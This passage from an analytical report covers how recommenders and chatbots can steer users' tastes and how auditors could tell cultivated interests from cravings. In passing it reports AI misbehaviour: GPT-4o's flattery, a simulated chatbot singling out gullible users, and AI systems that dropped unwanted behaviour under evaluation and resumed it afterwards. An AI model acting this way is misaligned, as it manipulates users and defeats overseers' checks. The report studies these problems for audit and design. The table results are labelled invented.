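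Their algorithm learns from other people's histories. It cuts each history into stretches and treats the last item in each stretch as the target. A neural network then learns to predict every item from the ones before it, the target and the user, by maximizing

P(item₁ | target, user) × P(item₂ | item₁, target, user) × …

To lead a new user to the target, the network picks a next item, adds it to the path and repeats until the path reaches the target or the steps run out. The network also learns a number for each user, called impressionability, which sets how heavily the target counts, so it can move more directly toward the target for users who seem easy to influence.

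Zhu and colleagues ran their evaluation on histories from public movie and music datasets, without live participants, and drew a random target for each user. On the movie data, 25.9% of the paths reached the target within 20 steps, compared with 7.3% for the best competing method. But the evaluation assumed that people accept every recommendation, so these percentages measure only how often the algorithms recommended the target.

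To estimate whether a path would make people more interested in the target, the researchers used another recommender as a stand-in for the users. It predicted people's next movies poorly, with the actual one among its top 20 predictions only 26% of the time. It was also trained on what people chose to watch. People who choose *Titanic* may go on to *The Notebook* because they already like romances, so their choices are little evidence of how someone would respond to *Titanic* after a system led him to it.

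Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, dropped the assumption that users accept everything. Their method scores each item afresh after every response:

score = chance that the user accepts the item × movement towards the target

The method represents tastes and items as lists of numbers, and calculates the movement as (item − user) · target. Suppose it is leading Finley from comedy to jazz. An ordinary comedy clip might have a 60% chance of acceptance but move Finley by 0, so it scores 0. A full jazz concert might have a 10% chance and a movement of 0.5, for a score of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A comedy sketch about a jazz band, with a 40% chance and a movement of 0.3, has the highest score, 0.12, so the method recommends it.

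In a simulation with 20 rounds of recommendations, this method increased users' interest in the target about four times as much as Zhu's did. But users accepted only 40% of its recommendations, compared with 56% for an ordinary recommender. The simulation moved a user's tastes a fifth of the way towards each accepted item, and the method is designed on the assumption that people change by a rule of this form. The test therefore shows that the method can steer people if their tastes change by such a rule.

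A recommender can also steer someone through their friends. In *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks*, Pan, Bi and colleagues (2024) propose showing the target item to a user's social contacts, whose interest may then influence the user. Their method balances the chance of success against the harm to the friends, who may miss items they would have liked better. They tested it in partly simulated experiments.

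### Who chose the target

Bart Knijnenburg and colleagues proposed recommenders for a different purpose, self-actualization. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (Jannach, Said and colleagues, 2024) describes these as systems that would help people develop, explore and understand their own tastes, and would support their decisions instead of replacing them. For example, a system might show Finley some music it expects Finley to dislike and some it can't make a prediction about. Finley could then find out where the system is wrong, and might learn something about their own tastes.

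Such a recommender could also use small steps. If Finley asked to get to know jazz, the comedy sketch about a jazz band might be an excellent place to start. The songs or clips could be the same whether the system is serving Finley's curiosity or a record label's sales target, so we have to look at how the target was set and what Finley can do about it:

| System | Who chooses the target | What the user knows | What happens if the user resists |
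|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Willemsen's playlists | The user | The genre and the purpose | The user can move the slider or stop listening |
| Nonnemaker and colleagues' small steps | The user | The genre and the purpose | The feedback version tries other paths |
| Zhu and colleagues' paths | The business | The design doesn't require telling them | The design assumes they won't |
| Bi and colleagues' scores | Whoever runs the system | The design doesn't require telling them | The system looks for another way to the same target |
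| Pan and colleagues' use of friends | Whoever runs the system | They may see only that a friend likes something | There may be no recommendation to refuse |

Nonnemaker and colleagues warn that a platform could use their method commercially by choosing the target genres itself. This would require no change to the algorithm. In *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) complain that most earlier work doesn't clearly specify how targets are chosen. Their system guides people towards less popular items so that creators get a fairer share of attention. That may be a good cause, but the people being guided might not have agreed to acquire new tastes for it.

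The order of a list can also influence which genre people choose to explore. Liang and Willemsen listed the genres furthest from each person's taste first to encourage exploration, and people mostly chose from the top of the list. This seems harmless when the instructions say to pick something new, but a company could use the same method to steer users' choices toward whatever it wants to sell.

It is sometimes acceptable for someone else to choose. Porcaro and colleagues decided that their participants would hear electronic music, but they explained the study and let people withdraw at any time. A good teacher also has a goal in mind before the pupil can appreciate it. In such cases, whether people know what is being done and can stop it matters more than who chose.

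In Bi's method, skipping an item changes the next step but not the target, so Finley also needs a way to say that jazz is no longer the goal.

### What nobody has measured yet

No field experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied what a commercial feed or chatbot offered people and then checked, after the offers stopped, whether they had gained a lasting interest. Nonnemaker's experiment is recent and used real people, but it was small and had no follow-up. *Let Me Introduce You* (2026) proposes that introductions to songs could help listeners explore and broaden what they play on streaming services. This is a promising way to trigger an interest, but people can listen more widely without developing a lasting interest in any of the music.

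We know even less about how chatbots affect people's tastes. Meta's week-long tests of its social chatbot measured how much people used it, but not whether, for example, a conversation about astronomy led anyone to buy a telescope. We don't know whether chatbots are better or worse than feeds at helping people develop interests, although chatbots can answer a beginner's questions, which feeds mostly can't.

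Jannach and colleagues blame part of the problem on how researchers test recommenders, and they call for longer studies of real users. Most studies check predictions against old data, with no people involved. Longer studies of real users are expensive, and a company that earns money from use has little reason to pay for a month in which it stops recommending things. But researchers can follow people after an intervention ends. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, an app kept recording people's use for six weeks after the payments to cut down had stopped.

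## Training signals that could reward lasting interest

Researchers can find out whether an interest has lasted by following people for weeks after recommendations stop. A system in training needs feedback much sooner and on far more choices, so its designers have to reward an early signal that tends to accompany lasting interest, even though any such signal also rewards other things.

### Engagement

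The usual argument for training on engagement is that people spend time on what they like. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform that reasons this way to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away, so refilling it is riskier than refilling a bowl of salad.

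Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self carries on to the next one automatically with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness". Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q, which they call the content's "span". With each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

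A visit lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average while the reflective self is still interested, and then for another p/(1 − p) items that only the impulsive self wants. This gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1. A platform could lengthen sessions from five items to nine in two ways:

| Content | q | p | Session length | Benefit to the user |
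|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Worthwhile for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A platform that records only session length can't tell the last two rows apart, even if it cares only about its users' welfare. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions grow to ten items, where the benefit has fallen to zero, and beyond that visits do more harm than good. The reflective self foresees this and stops opening the app, so the platform sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero.

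Gripping material may also be more valuable, so moreishness isn't always bad. If v = 2 + p in the same example, the user does best when p is about 0.55. But engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.90, where the user's benefit is again zero.

Unlike Becker and Murphy's model, this one doesn't include any effect of what the user watches on what they value later, so it doesn't describe how an interest grows.

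### How far ahead a user has to plan

Users can push back by refusing what they don't want, and *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this is worth the effort. Someone might open a music app at work wanting calm music, but also be a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting and tend to keep them listening longer. The app earns more from the singer's songs, and enough of its other users actually want them that it plays them by default.

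The reflective self decides whether to play what the app offers, and the impulsive self determines how long the listening lasts. Refusing the singer tells the app what kind of user it has, but the user loses the enjoyment of the song. If calm music is worth C and the singer is worth D, refusing pays only if the user plans more than this many recommendations ahead:

C / (C − D)

With C = 10, the user has to look more than five recommendations ahead if D = 8, and more than ten if D = 9. Less patient users go along with the app, so the app shapes their behavior instead of the other way round.

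Shirali then adds a button that costs the user a little effort, e, and signals a lack of interest. The required horizon becomes

(C − kD + e) / (C − D)

where k is how long calm music holds the user, as a fraction of how long the singer does. Suppose C = 10, D = 8 and e = 0.5. If the singer holds the user twice as long as calm music, k is 0.5 and the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.25. If the singer holds them ten times as long, it falls only to 4.85. The button therefore helps least against the most gripping material.

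These results assume idealized users who know what each item is worth to them and whose interests stay fixed during a session. A beginner doesn't yet know what an item is worth to them. Finley might well have pressed the button at the first jazz clip, and the app would have classified Finley as not a jazz fan. A costly click is a good way to protect an existing interest, but it could easily stop a new one from developing.

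### Tests that end too soon

Companies can also measure engagement too early. Knight starts from the economists' idea that experience builds taste and adds that people tire of too much of the same thing, so enjoyment rises with familiarity and then falls. Listeners may ignore a new style of music because it is bad or because they haven't heard enough of it yet.

Platforms generally test changes for weeks or months, but tastes in music take years to develop. Knight's example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the top-selling genre in America. A recommender that tested it on disco fans in 1978 would have seen low engagement and dropped it. The earlier example of comedy and jazz clips shows the same problem on a smaller scale, since comedy wins a test of three clips but jazz wins a test of ten.

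Knight also describes a mistake that a longer test might not correct. A platform may treat engagement as a fixed fact about the music when the platform's own choices helped produce that engagement. Suppose it overplays one style until listeners are sick of it. It learns to predict that people will tire of the style quickly, and the predictions are very accurate because it keeps overplaying the style. The platform never finds out what would have happened if it had given people a break from it.

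In Knight's model, a less accurate recommender can serve listeners better. Its mistakes expose them to unfamiliar music and give overplayed music time to regain its appeal, although too much randomness leaves them with songs that don't suit them. The system also can't use random exposure to pursue any particular change in the user. But new interests need more support than random exposure provides, since a beginner who gets one jazz clip by chance may wait a long time for the next.

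The hip-hop story shows that tastes can grow slowly. It doesn't show that a recommender would have prevented the genre's success, since radio stations avoided hip-hop for years and it succeeded anyway. A drawback of a longer test is that it gives a company more time to profit from cravings as well as interests. *The Shrinking Sweet Spot* (Di Matteo and Sacco, 2026) gives another reason to doubt even a very long test. In its simulation, listeners' tastes adapt to whatever is available, so people can come to prefer a poor selection, and their choices then can't show whether the selection was good.

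### Ratings and surveys

A rating records how someone feels about a reply or a video soon after seeing it. Ratings should therefore be harder to raise just by holding people's attention, but they reward whatever pleases people at that moment, including flattery.

This is part of what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025. In its longer account of the episode, OpenAI said thumbs-down ratings are often useful because they usually mean something went wrong. But it believed that adding the ratings, together with other changes made at the same time, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It also said users' feedback can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that the company has since changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but it doesn't explain how.

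*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the problem extends beyond one update. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. A flattering chatbot left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

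In these experiments, a training signal based on either ratings or people's intention to return would have favored the chatbot that gave worse advice. The experiments measured people's views after brief use, so we can't tell from them whether anyone acquired a lasting taste for flattery.

A company could ask people a week later whether they had learned anything, or whether they would choose to spend the time the same way again. A training signal based on their answers would give some credit to a demanding lesson that nobody enjoyed enough to rate highly.

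A system could learn to raise its survey scores without helping anyone. For example, it might praise a user's progress shortly before the survey appears, much as training Meta's chatbot to earn hearts made it say goodbye more often. Delaying the survey makes this harder, but fewer people will answer, and those who gave up in disgust may be the least likely to respond.

### Return visits

Going back to a subject unprompted is the best-supported sign of a lasting interest. Platforms usually measure whether people go back to the platform, which is slightly different. They can collect this without surveying users, and rewarding it should discourage clickbait that people later resent. But return visits are rare compared with clicks, and it is hard to tell which of last week's recommendations caused today's visit.

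Pinterest's engineers therefore looked for earlier behavior that predicts whether people return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* examines people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two. People who had saved images, followed a trail from one image to related ones, or looked closely at several kinds of material were more likely to return this often. Glancing at many kinds of material predicted a lower chance of doing so, after the engineers adjusted for how much people had seen.

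This fits what psychologists would expect, since depth matters more than variety in a growing interest. But the link between deep engagement and return is only a correlation. The engineers also found that people came back about two hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, and heavy users probably have longer sessions and return sooner for many reasons.

One of Pinterest's rewards comes unusually close to rewarding new interests. An image counts as new to a user if its similarity to every one of the user's known interests falls below a threshold. Training gives double weight to examples of the user engaging with such an image. In a live test on the home feed, this raised saves by 0.42% and the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content by 0.18%.

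The reward is given for a first encounter, though, which shows at most a triggered situational interest. If Finley saves a picture of a saxophone, that save gets extra weight. If Finley keeps coming back to jazz, it becomes a known interest and later pictures no longer qualify. Under this reward alone, a series of passing interests would score higher than one that developed. A reward for lasting interest would have to depend on whether Finley was still exploring jazz a month later.

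Pinterest also tried penalizing images that people opened and left within a second. The home feed's overall results improved, but engagement and retention fell among less frequent users. The engineers found that a half-second cutoff worked better for those users, and a later test with separate cutoffs avoided the decline. A signal tuned on frequent users can evidently be misleading about newcomers, which is worrying because most people with a new interest are newcomers to the subject.

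### Separating value from impulse

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious proposal, to use the timing of return visits to infer which earlier sessions were valuable. This assumes that a moreish session draws people back only for a short time afterwards, while a valuable one does so for longer.

In their model, the rate at which someone visits the platform is a base rate plus a contribution from every past session. A session that ended s units of time ago contributes

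a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

Here a₁ is the average number of further visits that the session directly triggers through the user's impulses, and it depends on how well the session suited them. Likewise, a₂ is the average number directly triggered through the user's goals, and it depends on how well the session served them. β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade. β₁ is larger than β₂, so the impulse effect fades faster.

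In most of the simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If a₁ and a₂ are equal, impulse contributes four times as much as value to the visit rate just after the session. One unit of time later, value contributes about five times as much as impulse. A company could estimate both effects from visit records and then rank items only by how well they serve the user's goals.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data would separate the two effects. On simulated users, their method achieved the highest benefit possible in the setup. Optimizing for engagement achieved little more than half that benefit, even when users' impulses and goals conflicted only mildly.

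The method needs a lot of data. One experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, equivalent to opening an app ten times a day for around 280 years. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from users who behave alike. Their proof also assumes that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, but an ordinary personalized feed learns from every visit.

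The bigger problem is that the method depends on impulses fading quickly. When the two effects lasted equally long in the simulation, the method could no longer separate them. Habits and cravings can last a long time, as the phone experiment and the research on addiction suggest. The method would wrongly count these lasting effects as value and recommend more of whatever produced them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive behavior. They also warn that a platform could raise its number of daily users by making every session leave people wanting more, so that they come straight back.

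Return visits can also miss real interests. Finley might buy a record player, join a jazz club and hardly open the app again. The app would log Finley as a lost customer even though its recommender had done a good job.

A better signal would be unprompted returns to the subject, such as Finley searching for a saxophonist without having just seen a clip or a notification. A system could game this too, by hiding jazz from people who love it so that they have to search, or by building a habit so strong that they return without a notification. If the company also asked people how satisfied they were, their answers would at least reveal annoyance at having to search.

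Training a system on return visits can reward it for creating cravings. Asking users later whether they regret the time they spent would detect some of these cases, such as someone who opens an app every night and wishes they hadn't. But a user whose tastes have narrowed may regret nothing, and a beginner may regret an hour of difficult music that they would have come to enjoy after ten. Regret is most useful as a warning when it persists among people who keep coming back.

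### Penalizing changes that look unsafe

Designers could instead keep engagement as the main reward but limit how the system may earn it. Carroll and colleagues proposed that a company predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it, and penalize shifts that stray too far from those the company considers safe.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so their method infers them from old logs. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from what the user has seen and chosen so far. An assumed rule then turns those preferences into predicted choices, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match what people chose. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it pick some items, use the network to simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat. This produces a simulated future in which the user's preferences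 can drift.

They compare this future with two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The training objective gives equal weight to how engaging the chosen items are under the user's current preferences, the initial ones and those from the random feed.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. For recommenders with a long horizon, the scores were:

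| Training | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Penalty, trained on the simulated users themselves | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Penalty, trained on the network's model of those users | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept people much closer to both baselines. Some of this improvement is guaranteed, because training rewarded the same three scores that the table reports. The last row is more informative because it shows that a company might get most of the benefit with a model learned from logs, at least if its real users were as simple as these.

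The learned model also overestimated how well risky recommenders would score. When the researchers used it to train a recommender without a penalty, the model estimated a total of 7.17 across the three scores, but they added up to 3.36. The model still ranked the penalized recommender higher. In a real product, training might find behavior that scores well only because the model's predictions about people are wrong.

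The penalty can also hold back a welcome interest. Suppose Finley now gets 1.0 from a jazz clip, but would have got 0 at the start and 0.1 after a random feed. A comedy clip is worth 0.5 by all three standards. Jazz scores 1.0 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.1 and comedy scores 1.5, so the system shows comedy, although Finley now enjoys jazz twice as much. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless shifts, and describe it as a cautious choice when nobody can list all the good shifts.

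The random feed is also biased toward whatever fills most of the platform's catalog. If most of the catalog is short clips, most random recommendations will be too, and a drift toward short clips will count as natural.

### Removing the reason to change people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to remove the system's reason for changing people's preferences, rather than penalize the changes. The approach suits what the paper calls "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs, where it is hard to specify which outcomes are good and deliberate influence can easily do harm.

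They illustrate it with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long path earns 1 point, because the ice cream has melted by the time the robot arrives. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can shove that person into a river. An ordinary reward-maximizing robot shoves the person and takes the short path.

Farquhar and colleagues propose calculating the robot's reward as if the person would stay where they are, whatever the robot does. The robot then gains nothing by shoving the person, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot can still use the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but earns no reward for causing them.

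For a feed, the delicate part is the user's preferences. The system scores each recommendation as if those preferences would develop as they would under some default, and it ignores any reward that comes from changing them. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, this removes the path to reward that runs through the user's later preferences.

Farquhar and colleagues tried three defaults in Krueger's simulated news site: preferences under random recommendations, preferences that drift by an assumed rule, and preferences frozen at the start. All three slowed the drift in readers' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy. None stopped it, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive to influence preferences protects people only if unintended influence is mostly harmless, which the researchers say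 is hard to prove.

Under a path-specific objective, the feed in the comedy and jazz example would never start Finley on jazz, because the first jazz clip is less likely to succeed than a comedy clip and the system gets no credit for the better odds later. But if a friend took Finley to concerts, the feed would detect the new taste and serve jazz. The safe-shift penalty might keep discouraging this, because the new taste differs from Finley's initial preferences. A path-specific objective is therefore better for interests that grow elsewhere, though neither method rewards a system for teaching a user to enjoy something new.

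The scheme could also reward a system for creating a craving. In the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues still let the system build users' loyalty, meaning how often they come back, assuming it would do so by giving good service. A real feed could build loyalty through habit instead. To prevent this, designers would have to treat loyalty as delicate too, and would then lose much of the reward they wanted to keep.

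Beyond a single step, designers can't use ordinary experiments to measure how much of a reward came through a change in someone's preferences. They have to simulate the user or make assumptions about how people change, so they again risk relying on a faulty model.

### What companies say they optimize for

In an August 2025 post, OpenAI said that it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, and announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

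Companies also benefit when users return. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users, and describes advertising as a source of revenue when people are close to a decision. These user counts don't show why people return. A student who learns a lot from ChatGPT every evening and someone who visits daily for flattery would count equally, and Cheng's experiments suggest that returning for flattery is a real possibility.

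Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. We go back to such a person because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. This is close to the distinction between interest and craving, but the constitution states it as an intention and doesn't provide a way to measure it.

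Other companies are more direct about seeking engagement. Nie and colleagues wrote that their work on Meta's social chatbot aimed to increase engagement, and Pinterest's engineers say their goals are long-term engagement and retention.

Outsiders can check parts of these statements by testing whether a chatbot flatters people, seeing whether the break reminders appear, and reading X's code to find out which actions its ranking model predicts. OpenAI's two posts don't reveal how much return visits count when the company trains a model or chooses which version to release. They also don't report what happened to return visits when the company changed its use of feedback after the GPT-4o episode. That information would help show whether OpenAI had accepted any drop in use in exchange for better answers.

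## How an auditor could tell the two apart

A company's account of its own goals doesn't show what its product has done to people, so an auditor would have to examine the users as well as the system. Separate lines of research on interest, habit and tampering suggest seven tests. The combined list is this report's own, not an established audit standard, and how well the tests work together is unknown.

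In the table, a false alarm means the auditor flagged a change that most people would welcome, and a miss means the auditor failed to flag one that they would object to.

| Test | What to measure | Data needed | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | How often people return to the subject after recommendations stop | Random withdrawal, then at least a month of activity logs | A young interest fades because it still needed support | A habit or craving outlasts the feed |
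| Pursuit elsewhere | Concerts, books, lessons and listening on other services | Diaries or records from outside the company, with consent | Someone lacks the money or time, or lives far from any concert | An obsession spreads into the rest of someone's life |
| Knowledge | Gains on a test of the subject itself | Equally hard tests before and after | Someone learns things the test doesn't cover | An obsessed user knows a great deal |
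| Need for prompts | Share of sessions that start without a recommendation, notification or streak reminder | A timed log of every prompt and of how each session began | Friends with the same interest keep sending invitations | Bedtime replaces the notification as the cue |
| Endorsement | Approval of such a change in advance, and of the actual change later | Surveys by someone other than the company | A beginner rejects what they would have come to value | The system produced the approval |
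| Ease of stopping | Whether people who try to cut back succeed, and whether the controls keep working | Offers to cut back at random times, and logs of what the feed did next | Someone absorbed in a subject overruns a limit and doesn't mind | A contented user never tries to stop |
| Learned policy | How far recommendations differ from those of a system trained as if it couldn't affect preferences | Training code, logs and several training runs | A music service learns to space out people's favorite songs | The system changes people by accident |

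Checking whether a person persists with an interest, pursues it elsewhere, knows about it and needs prompts to continue helps show whether a system has cultivated that interest, because these are based on the marks of a developing interest. Whether the person endorses the change and can easily stop bears on whether it came about acceptably. Only the comparison of policies tests for tampering, which depends on why the system changed the person. An auditor should therefore report the results separately instead of adding them up.

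The tests are more useful together because they fail in different cases. A craving can look like an interest because it persists after someone stops using the feed, but a person with only a craving probably won't have learned to recognize a saxophonist by ear.

Endorsement is hard to measure because asking about it can change the answer. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system changed them can predispose them to say yes. Kanwal and Tran treat every question about preferences as an intervention, because people often form preferences on the spot. People's answers depend on the wording and order of the questions, and on whether they have to choose, rate or name a price. Asking Finley in January about becoming a jazz fan could start the interest that the auditor wants to measure. To check for such effects, the auditor can interview a random half of users before and after,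 and the other half only afterwards. If the two halves answer differently at the end, the first interview affected the answers.

To assess how easily users can stop, the auditor should check what the controls do, regardless of what people think of them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) distinguishes feeling in control from having control. It cites research in which dummy controls could make users more satisfied, and in which users could overlook even large effects of working controls.

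The policy test follows Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploited tampering. An auditor with the training code could train an ordinary version of the system on simulated users whose tastes respond to recommendations and a fixed-taste version on users whose tastes don't, then give both the same listening histories. Training involves random choices, so some disagreement will come from chance, and the auditor should train each version several times. Suppose two runs of the ordinary version disagree on 8% of recommendations. If the ordinary and fixed-taste versions disagree on 9%, there is little sign of tampering, but 30% would need an explanation.

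Carroll and colleagues describe a related idea from Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. An auditor could retrain the system with simulated users who are easier or harder to influence. If the system gives beginners a run of jazz only when jazz changes their tastes, it has learned to use its influence. Both checks depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

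### A hypothetical audit of a music service

Suppose an auditor recruits 6,000 adults who subscribe to a music service and play almost no jazz. At the start, they take a short listening test and say how they would feel about a service changing their tastes. The auditor then randomly gives each of them one of three feeds for twelve weeks:

- **The current feed** is the service's ordinary recommender.
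- **The baseline feed** offers everyone the same new releases and editors' picks.
- **The fixed-taste feed** uses the same data and reward as the current one, but its training treats listeners' tastes as beyond its influence.

After week 12, a random half of each group loses all recommendations and notifications for six weeks and can only search or play saved music. The other half keeps them, so the auditor can separate the effect of removing them from the effect of, say, the summer holidays. The auditor has to name jazz as the genre of interest in advance, because picking whichever genre grew most for each listener would show growth in every group by chance.

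The numbers below are invented. They show what the auditor might find among people who lost their recommendations:

| Result | Baseline feed | Current feed, if it cultivates an interest | Current feed, if it creates a craving or habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours of jazz in week 12 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Weekly hours of jazz in week 18 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Daily visits in week 18 that end without playing anything | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
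| Gain on a 40-point listening test | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Jazz concerts, books or lessons per 100 people, weeks 13 to 18 | 2 | 25 | 2 |
| Share who succeed when they try to cut back | 80% | 80% | 35% |
| Whole-day mood in week 18, compared with people who kept the feed | Same | Same or slightly worse | Better |

Listening should fall somewhat even if the interest is real, because nothing prompts it anymore. In the last column, people have mostly stopped playing jazz but keep opening the app, and they feel better without the recommendations. Ratings of single sessions could miss that improvement, as in the earlier model of the short-sighted user.

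Real results would probably be messier. If people still played hours of jazz in week 18 and knew a lot about it, but few could skip an evening, obsession would be a better explanation than a healthy interest. If they stopped playing jazz but kept what they had learned, support for the interest may have ended too early. The auditor could offer those listeners a concert ticket a few months later and see who takes it.

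Comparing the current feed with the fixed-taste feed helps the auditor explain why the change happened. Suppose the current feed gives beginners far more jazz in the first two weeks than the fixed-taste feed does, even though they skip most of it, and gains extra listening later. That would be strong evidence that the system had learned to change tastes for reward. The company would then have to defend this even if its listeners were thriving, for instance by showing that they knew about it and could opt out. If both feeds left listeners equally hooked, the reward for changing tastes would be unlikely to be the cause, and the auditor should look at features such as autoplay.

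Dropouts can bias the comparison. The people most attached to their recommendations may quit the study in week 13 or switch to a rival service, leaving a sample of people who find withdrawal easy. The auditor should count these departures as results and, with participants' consent, collect their records from other services.

### When a chatbot remembers its user

A chatbot with memory keeps notes on its user between conversations. It also writes its own material, so the treatment differs between users and keeps changing. An auditor therefore has to make memory part of the experiment. The auditor could turn memory on for some users and off for others, then, after the withdrawal period, return the chatbot with its notes to half of the users who had memory on and without them to the other half. Someone interested in jazz can carry on with a blank chatbot after some tedious repetition, but someone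 attached to the chatbot itself may not want to.

The auditor can also rerun one conversation, changing only the stored notes about the user. Suppose a user asks whether to skip a family dinner to keep talking about John Coltrane. In one copy, the notes describe the user as lonely and responsive to praise, and in the other as busy and sociable. A good friend might answer those two people differently, so a difference alone proves little. But if the chatbot encourages only the lonely user to skip the dinner, it may have learned which users it can persuade to keep talking, just as the simulated chatbot learned to identify the gullible 2% from their background descriptions.

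Several of the seven tests need adjusting for chatbots. Taking away a chatbot removes a source of instruction as well as a trigger, so people should have other help, such as a library or a tutor, during the withdrawal. They should take the knowledge test without the chatbot, since a user who has learned to ask good questions may still not know the answers. A person should conduct the interviews about endorsement, because a chatbot that has talked with someone for months could easily influence what they say about it. Testing whether users pursue the interest elsewhere makes little sense when the interest is in a companion chatbot, so the auditor could instead ask whether the user now sees more or less of other people.

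A chatbot may also behave differently when someone is testing it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) cites AI systems that stopped unwanted behavior during an evaluation and resumed it afterwards. Logs of ordinary use by people who have agreed to take part are therefore more reliable evidence than scripted conversations. The company should also keep the same model throughout, or at least record every update, because otherwise an effect of the new model could be mistaken for an effect of memory.

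### Why averages mislead

An audit can follow all of this advice and still find nothing because it looks at the average user. Suppose that a system shifts 2% of its users by one standard deviation on some measure of preference and leaves everyone else alone. The mean moves by 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 standard deviations. To detect a shift of d standard deviations in the mean, an experiment needs roughly this many users in each arm:

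n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With d = 0.02, n is about 39,000. The music audit has 1,000 people in each of its six groups, so comparing two groups would reliably detect only shifts of about 0.125 standard deviations or more, roughly six times the size of a 0.02 shift. Even if an auditor detected an average shift of 0.02, it might mean that everyone had moved imperceptibly, and shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

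Counting extreme users instead of averaging scores still requires a large sample. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people are normally more than two standard deviations above the mean. The harmful system would raise this to about 2.5%, and detecting that difference would take around 50,000 users per arm. Measuring everyone beforehand helps more. If earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the number of users needed to compare averages from 39,000 per arm to about 14,000.

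An auditor gains most from knowing in advance which users are likely to be vulnerable. If the auditor could identify the vulnerable 2% perfectly, 16 of them per arm would be enough, and finding those 16 would mean screening 800 people. No questionnaire is that accurate, but if one flagged 5% of users and a fifth of those were vulnerable, the auditor would need about 400 flagged people per arm. Finding them would mean screening about 8,000 people, a fifth of the original number. The questionnaire could plausibly ask about loneliness, youth, past addiction and failed attempts to cut back. The phone experiment suggests that screening is worthwhile, since self-control problems affected some participants far more than others.

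The auditor has to choose the groups before seeing the results, because testing twenty groups at a 5% significance level produces one false alarm on average even if the system has no effect. It would be wrong to assign vulnerable people to a feed that the auditor suspects of harming them. If they already use that feed, the auditor can randomly move some of them to a safer one.

### How outsiders examine feeds now

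Outsiders can rarely run such an experiment. Carroll and colleagues note that monitoring a working recommender is hard without its owner's permission, which owners seldom give because the conclusions could hurt their reputation. Each of the available methods is a partial substitute.

Researchers can create scripted accounts that, for example, watch every jazz clip to the end and skip everything else. These accounts show how quickly a feed narrows and whether the "not interested" button still works in the third week. But a script has no tastes to change, so this method can't show how the feed affects people.

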